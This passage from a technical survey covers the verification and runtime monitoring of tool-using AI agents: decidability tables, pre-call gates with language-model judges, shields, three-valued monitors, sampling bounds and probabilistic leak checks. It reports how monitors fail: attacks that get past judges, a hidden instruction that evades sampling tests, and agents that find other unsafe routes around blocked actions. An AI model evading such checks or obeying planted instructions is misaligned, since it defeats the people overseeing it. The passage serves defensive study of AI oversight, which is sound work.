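Satisfiability needs a different method, because the algorithm must find an infinite trace. It starts with all configurations and repeatedly removes those from which time cannot keep advancing. Removing an obligation never makes the rest of the formula harder to satisfy, so the sets this process produces are downward-closed. A shrinking sequence of downward-closed sets always stops changing, again by Higman's lemma, so the process ends. A similar process for lossy queues may never end, because its sets are upward-closed and can keep shrinking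 forever.

The table applies to infinite traces unless otherwise noted. The policies are register automata in the first three rows and timed automata in the others.

| Specification language | Does some trace satisfy it? | Does every trace of a policy satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| safety fragment with one register | decidable | decidable |
| the same with past operators or a second register | undecidable | undecidable |
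| full LTL with one register | undecidable | undecidable |
| Safety MTL | decidable | decidable |
| full MTL on finite traces | decidable | decidable |
| full MTL | undecidable | undecidable |
| full MTL with whole-number timestamps, or without exact delays | decidable | decidable |

The approach in the last row keeps liveness by measuring time less precisely. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does this for signals such as temperature or speed. Verification in the usual logic for signals is undecidable in general, but the paper assumes that the system samples each signal at fixed ticks, which gives a decidable fragment with both safety and liveness properties.

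Restricting a logic to safety does not always make it decidable. HyperLTL formulas can compare several traces, for example to require that secret inputs never affect what an outsider sees. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) shows that satisfiability stays undecidable even when the temporal part of the formula is a safety property, although a search can then confirm that any unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. The paper also identifies a decidable fragment that can express some liveness properties, such as "for every agent there is another that receives its message at some point".

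### Gates that act before each tool call

Ray studies a gate that sits between a language-model agent and its tools. Before each call, the gate receives the proposed action and the actions already carried out, then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. The gate must never let a violation through, and if the agent's proposals comply with the specification, it must not change any of them. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the specification is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the specification's good prefixes, which are the histories that are not yet bad.

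Ray's gate can't enforce liveness properties, such as the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow it, because a confirmation may follow. If none comes, the money has already gone. A monitor that can hold actions back could delay the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate has to decide immediately. Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't expand the set of rules it can enforce.

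The theorem assumes that the gate can read every fact the rule mentions. A gate can compare names and add up amounts exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, so Ray uses language models as judges. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes that included attempts to make it misbehave. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, 4 succeeded, but the gate blocked 78% of all calls and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate blocked 12% of calls and 30 attacks succeeded, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

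A blocked call can also change what the agent does next. When Ray compared 389 episodes with and without the stricter gate, five attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. Recordings of an agent without a gate therefore cannot show exactly how it will behave with one.

### Rules that never forbid anything

A rule that can never be violated is probably a mistake, so a designer would like a tool that finds such rules. Ray proved that no such tool can handle every rule with two counters. The proof turns a two-counter machine, including its zero tests, into a rule about two actions, *tick* and *safe*. Each *tick* carries out one instruction, and *safe* ends the simulation, after which the rule imposes no further restrictions. A *tick* that halts the machine violates the rule, so the rule can be violated exactly when the machine halts.

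Checking a policy against such rules is undecidable too, even if the policy has only one state. An agent that performs *tick* forever satisfies the rule exactly when the machine never halts.

Ray also describes a fragment in which an algorithm can decide, using polynomial memory, whether a rule forbids anything. Its rules combine up to three kinds of component:

- **Registers** store values such as a user's name and compare them for equality, which is enough for "only the person who logged in may read the file".
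- **Per-key records** keep a finite state and some counters for each key, such as a recipient. An action names one key and can read or change only that key's record.
- **Global counters** enforce limits on totals, such as all payments together.

Counters can only go up, and a rule can compare a counter only with a constant. If a rule could compare counters with each other, it could use one to count increments and another to count decrements. The two would be equal exactly when the simulated counter is zero, so the rule could again simulate a two-counter machine.

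A per-key record can also express the approval rule for individual recipients, which formulas with one register and future operators cannot. Each recipient's record starts as "unapproved", an approval changes it to "approved", and a payment while the record is "unapproved" is a violation.

### A daily cap for each recipient

Suppose no recipient may get more than 100 dollars a day. Each key consists of a recipient and a day, and has a counter for the total paid. A payment violates the rule if it would raise the total above 100. Otherwise, the counter increases by the amount of the payment.

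| Payment | Key | New total for that key |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ann, Monday | 50 |
| 60 | Ann, Tuesday | 60 |
| 70 | Ben, Tuesday | 70 |
| 30 | Ann, Tuesday | 90 |
| 20 | Ann, Tuesday | 110, a violation |

Each day has a new key, so no counter has to be reset. The date must come from a clock the agent cannot control, because an agent that could choose the date could evade the cap.

This rule has no finite automaton because there are infinitely many keys and possible totals. In two steps, we can reduce the question of whether the rule forbids anything to a finite search.

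The first step reduces the problem to a single key, which is one recipient on one day. Every violation happens at a particular key, here Ann on Tuesday. Only payments to Ann on Tuesday affect her total for that day, so the payments of 60, 30 and 20 still violate the rule if we delete all other payments from the history. Conversely, any violation with a single key is a violation of the whole rule. Since all keys follow the same rule, it is enough to check one, and it can be any recipient and day.

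In the second step, the algorithm treats every total above 100 as 101, because such a total can never fall back to 100 or less. It also treats every payment above 100 dollars as 101 dollars. This leaves 102 possible totals, from 0 to 101, and the search soon finds that a single payment of 101 dollars violates the rule.

The result is obvious for a simple cap, but the method also works for rules with several stages, such as a lower cap after a recipient changes bank details. A cap of a million dollars takes only seven digits to write but gives about a million possible totals, so the number of states can be exponential in the length of the rule. As in LTL model checking, the search still needs only polynomial memory.

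The argument fails for rules that connect different recipients, because they don't fit the per-key component. No single recipient is enough to show a violation of "No more than ten recipients a day," and "Ann never gets more than Ben" compares two counters.

One witness is enough to analyse the rule, but not to enforce it. Any key's total could later exceed the cap, so a gate must keep a total for every key it has encountered, and its memory grows with the number of recipients and days.

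### Checking a policy against the cap

When there is a policy to check, the algorithm runs the complete policy, guesses one recipient and day, and tracks only the total paid to that recipient on that day. It cannot delete the payments to other recipients, because an agent that pays Ann only after it has paid Ben would never produce a history without the payment to Ben.

Suppose an agent pays invoices of 40 dollars each as they arrive, for any number of possible recipients. Three invoices from Ann on one day bring her total to 120 dollars, so the policy violates the cap. Now suppose the agent makes at most two payments a day in total. The recipients' names don't affect how many payments it makes, so the checker only has to record whether each invoice comes from the watched recipient. On the watched day, the state consists of the number of payments so far (0, 1 or 2) and the number that went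 to the watched recipient. There are only six possible combinations, and the watched recipient's total never exceeds 80 dollars in any of them. The policy therefore stays within the cap for every recipient on every day.

This check works because the policy has only a few states once names are replaced by "watched" and "other". If policies can be arbitrary programs, no algorithm can check them all against the cap, by the same reduction from the halting problem used for G ¬pay. An algorithm can still decide whether the cap forbids anything.

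## What monitoring and sampling can settle when no algorithm decides

An engineer usually needs to check only one policy, so unrolling, an inductive invariant or a certificate may still give a proof even when no algorithm can check every policy in the class. If none does, the engineer can monitor the agent as it runs, or run it many times and count violations. Neither method requires access to the policy's code or weights, but what each can establish depends on the form of the specification.

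### Three verdicts

A monitor sees only the part of the trace that has happened so far. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) therefore give an LTL formula one of three values on a finite history:

- **satisfied**, if every continuation satisfies the formula
- **violated**, if no continuation satisfies it, so that the history is a bad prefix
- **not yet known**, in all other cases.

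The monitor runs two bad-prefix automata side by side, one for the formula and one for its negation. If the history is a bad prefix of the negation, every continuation satisfies the formula. The combined automaton can be very large, so the program by Bauer and colleagues tracks only the current sets of possible states instead of building it in full.

Here are the verdicts for one trace of the office agent. A question mark means "not yet known".

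| Step | Events and action | Approval rule | Revocation rule | Reply rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request, ask | ? | ? | ? |
| 1 | approve, reply | satisfied | ? | ? |
| 2 | pay | satisfied | ? | ? |
| 3 | request, revoke, log | satisfied | ? | ? |
| 4 | pay | satisfied | violated | ? |
| 5 | reply | satisfied | violated | ? |

Once the monitor outputs "satisfied" or "violated", the verdict never changes. For a safety property, the monitor detects any violation after finitely many steps, even if the policy is an arbitrary program. But if the agent never pays after a revocation, the verdict on the revocation rule stays "not yet known" forever.

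A monitor can never reach a verdict on the reply rule, because after any history the agent could answer every request from then on, which would satisfy the rule, or ignore the next request forever, which would violate it. If the rule set a two-step deadline for replies, the monitor could detect violations.

With a model of the closed loop, a monitor can sometimes reach a verdict that it could not reach from the trace alone. Suppose that in the model the agent never replies after a revocation. If a request is still pending when the manager revokes permission, the monitor can immediately report a violation of the reply rule. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes how to build such monitors from a finite model, including for observers who see only some of the propositions.

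### Monitorable properties

A property is monitorable if every finite history has a continuation after which the monitor outputs "satisfied" or "violated". All safety properties are monitorable. If some continuation of a history violates the property, that continuation has a bad prefix, and if none does, the history already guarantees satisfaction. The same argument works for co-safety properties, such as "the agent eventually pays", in which every satisfying trace has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction.

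| Specification | Can the verdict be "satisfied"? | Can it be "violated"? | Monitorable? | Verdict on every trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Approval rule | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Revocation rule | no | yes | yes | no |
| F pay | yes | no | yes | no |
| G log ∨ F approve | yes | no | yes | no |
| Revocation rule and reply rule together | no | yes | yes | no |
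| Reply rule | no | no | no | no |

The fifth specification is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. It is monitorable because an approval could arrive after any history. But if the agent stops logging and no approval ever comes, the trace violates the formula and the monitor never detects it.

Monitorability is also a weak guarantee for the combined rule in the sixth row. The rule is monitorable because the monitor can still detect a payment after a revocation at any point, but the monitor will never detect an ignored request. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, note that any property becomes monitorable once it forbids some finite pattern of events. A monitor that watches only for this pattern may be small and almost useless.

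The monitor is guaranteed to reach a verdict on every trace only if the formula is equivalent to a bounded LTL formula. Such formulas are exactly those in LTL that are both safety and co-safety properties.

An algorithm can test whether a formula is monitorable by building the monitor and checking that a final verdict is reachable from each of the monitor's reachable states. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the specification is a Büchi automaton. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) reports the same complexity for LTL formulas, but Diekert and colleagues later described that case as open, with a lower bound of PSPACE-hardness and an upper bound of EXPSPACE. Bollig cites the same bounds in 2026. Diekert and colleagues also prove that testing whether an LTL formula is a liveness property is EXPSPACE-complete, although some researchers had believed that polynomial memory was enough.

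### Halting the agent before a violation

A monitor can also intervene. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proves that they can enforce only safety properties, because of three limits:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so it cannot enforce rules that compare runs. One such rule is that secret inputs must never influence public outputs.
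2. It cannot allow an unacceptable history in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the run might end there.
3. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. This rule has the same form as the revocation rule, and a two-state monitor can enforce it. In another example, a seller has received a payment. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

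Some safety properties also can't be enforced by halting the program. For example, halting can't enforce a rule that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if the limit is set in program execution steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no more steps. Limited memory can also prevent enforcement, though not for LTL safety properties.

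### Shielding

A shield sits between a learned policy and its environment. Like Ray's gate, it can replace a forbidden action and let the agent continue. It has to look ahead, because sometimes no permitted action is left to substitute.

Suppose the office agent must follow both the logging rule and the reply rule with a two-step deadline. It takes one action per step, after seeing that step's events. A client sends a request at step 2, so the deadline allows a reply at step 2, 3 or 4. But the agent must log at steps 2 and 4, which leaves only step 3. If the policy proposes to pass at step 3, that breaks no rule immediately, but the agent would then have to both log and reply at step 4. The shield must therefore replace the pass with a reply.

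A designer can find such dead ends in advance by combining the bad-prefix automaton with a finite model of the environment and working backwards from the violated states. A state is lost if the environment can produce events after which every available action leads to a violated or lost state. The computation ends because there are finitely many states. If the initial state is not lost, the shield allows exactly the actions that avoid lost states.

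The resulting guarantee covers any policy, including a neural network too large to analyse, as long as the model includes everything the real environment can do.

This method relies on the specification being a safety property. If the reply rule has no deadline, passing is never a mistake at any single step, because the agent can still reply later. A shield that blocks only irreparable mistakes would therefore allow every pass, and the agent could postpone its reply forever. To prevent this, the shield would have to impose a deadline.

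Blocking actions can also leave an agent unable to do its job. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents carrying out transactions, in which a runtime check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but it illustrates the difference between checking actions one at a time and enforcing a rule over a whole trace.

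### What clean runs can establish

Shields and monitors act during a run. An engineer can estimate beforehand how often a policy will break a rule by testing the policy on sample runs. This works best for rules with a fixed horizon, because each run then gives a definite result.

Suppose the rule forbids payments in the first 100 steps, and the agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a violation. If the probability of a violation were more than 0.001 per run, the probability of 3,000 runs without a violation would be less than 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.0497. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 0.001 per run.

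In general, after n clean runs the upper bound with confidence 1 − α is

1 − α^(1/n),

which for 95% confidence is about 3/n. With 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million runs.

The calculation works even if the policy is an arbitrary program, provided every run finishes. It leaves several risks uncovered:

- **Rare violations.** A bound of 0.001 is compatible with ten violations in 10,000 runs.
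- **Later steps.** The agent may make a forbidden payment at step 101.
- **Different inputs.** Suppose the agent pays whenever a message contains a certain hidden instruction, and one test run in 10,000 includes such a message. The chance of seeing 3,000 clean runs is then about 74%. An attacker who sends this message every time will succeed every time.
- **A different policy.** A new model version, a changed prompt or memory carried over from earlier runs can change the probability.

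### Why samples are not enough for G ¬bad

Without a fixed horizon, even a very large sample may provide almost no information. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies algorithms that learn a policy for an unknown finite Markov decision process from samples of its transitions. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's probability of satisfying an LTL formula must be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

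It has been proved that an algorithm can give this guarantee for every environment if and only if the formula has a fixed horizon. Restricting full LTL to Safety LTL is therefore not enough, because G ¬bad is a Safety LTL formula with no fixed horizon. The formula must be equivalent to a bounded LTL formula.

To see why G ¬bad fails, suppose the office agent has an open case and can use tool A or tool B at each step. Each time it is used, one of the tools closes the case for good with a small probability p, and the other makes a forbidden payment with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that always uses the tool that closes the case never makes a forbidden payment, while an agent that always uses the other tool eventually makes one with probability 1.

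Until the case closes or a forbidden payment occurs, the samples contain no information about which tool is which. Yang and colleagues show that any learning algorithm with the required guarantee needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, this is 2,302 samples. For p = 0.000001, it is about 2.3 million. The learner doesn't know p, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

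The example also shows why testing a single policy can fail. An agent that always uses tool A satisfies G ¬bad with probability zero if A is the dangerous tool and one otherwise. If p is one in a million, a 3,000-step test will look the same in both cases 99.7% of the time.

A horizon of 100 steps removes the problem. With the same p, even the wrong tool has at most a 0.0001 probability of causing a forbidden payment in that time. If p is large enough to matter within the horizon, the learner can detect it with a reasonable number of samples.

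For other formulas without a fixed horizon, the proof uses a trace that repeats a cycle forever. After any number of repetitions, the environment can leave the cycle and reverse the formula's truth value. The proof hides this exit from the learner by making it very unlikely, just as the halting reduction hides a violation behind a program that may run for a very long time.

In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that existing learning algorithms needed more samples as p decreased from 0.1 to 0.001. They also describe ways to obtain a weaker or more limited guarantee. For example, if the engineer knows a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities, a guarantee is possible for environments that respect that bound. Alternatively, an algorithm can report the best ε it can achieve within a time budget, although this may be 1, which is no guarantee.

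### When the detectors make mistakes

Monitors also depend on correct observations. An exact rule such as "never send personal data to an outsider" is hard to enforce if a fallible classifier decides which files contain personal data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the probability that the agent's next action breaks such a rule. The monitor blocks the action if the bound exceeds a chosen limit.

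Suppose an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b and sends the merged file to an outsider. A classifier gives a 90% probability that file a is sensitive and a 20% probability that file b is. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The merged file is sensitive if file b is, or if file a is and the redaction fails.

If all three events were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. But the tool might fail only on sensitive files, which would raise the first term to 0.1. It might also fail only when b is harmless, so the two ways of leaking data would never overlap. The worst case is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks every action with a risk of at least 30% would block this one if it used the worst case, but allow it if it assumed independence.

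Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This gives an optimisation problem of polynomial size, whose answer may be higher than the true worst case but never lower.

The bound depends on three assumptions:

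- The engineer knows upper and lower limits on how likely each initial fact and each tool failure is. For a redaction tool with no failures in 300 tests, the formula for clean runs gives an upper limit of about 1%, with 95% confidence.
- The rules for how each tool passes on sensitive data are correct. A copied file, for example, is sensitive exactly if the original is.
- An attacker cannot affect the error rates, for example by writing text that the classifier is likely to misjudge.

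The tests used 197 recorded runs from Intercode-NL2Bash, an agent benchmark that consists of shell commands, and 377 from ATBench, an agent benchmark that includes other tools. The Intercode runs didn't send data to anyone, so the researchers added a final step that did. They generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random and left out tasks too complex for an exact calculation. The correct answer for each run was whether its exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, so the results don't measure how often real data leaked.

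For Intercode with a limit of 20%, the results were:

| Method | Share of risky runs blocked | Share of blocked runs that were risky | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| new method | 100% | 100% | 221 ms |
| Praline, an earlier tool that also allows for correlations | 100% | 97.9% | 1,015 ms |
| random sampling that assumes independence | 60.0% | 100% | not reported |
| a yes-or-no threshold for each detector | 71.6% | 98.6% | not reported |

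The new method also blocked every risky run at limits of 50% and 80%, and on ATBench at all three limits. Its only unnecessary blocks in these tests were on ATBench at the 80% limit, where 98.3% of the blocked runs were risky. It took 1,927 milliseconds on average on a third set of tasks, about information leaks in cryptographic software, while Praline took 330.

Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. When the researchers specified that all the input files in a run were positively correlated, only 60.6% of the runs that the sampling method blocked at the 20% limit were risky. For the new method, which can account for known correlations, the figure was 98.2%.

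Over long runs, the worst-case bound can rise to 100% even if every individual risk is small. Suppose an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% probability of being sensitive. In the worst case, exactly one file is sensitive in every run, so the bound is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues note that no method can avoid this without more information about the correlations. They also have no general way to model scripts that an agent writes during a run, because the monitor can only apply rules for passing on sensitive data that already exist.
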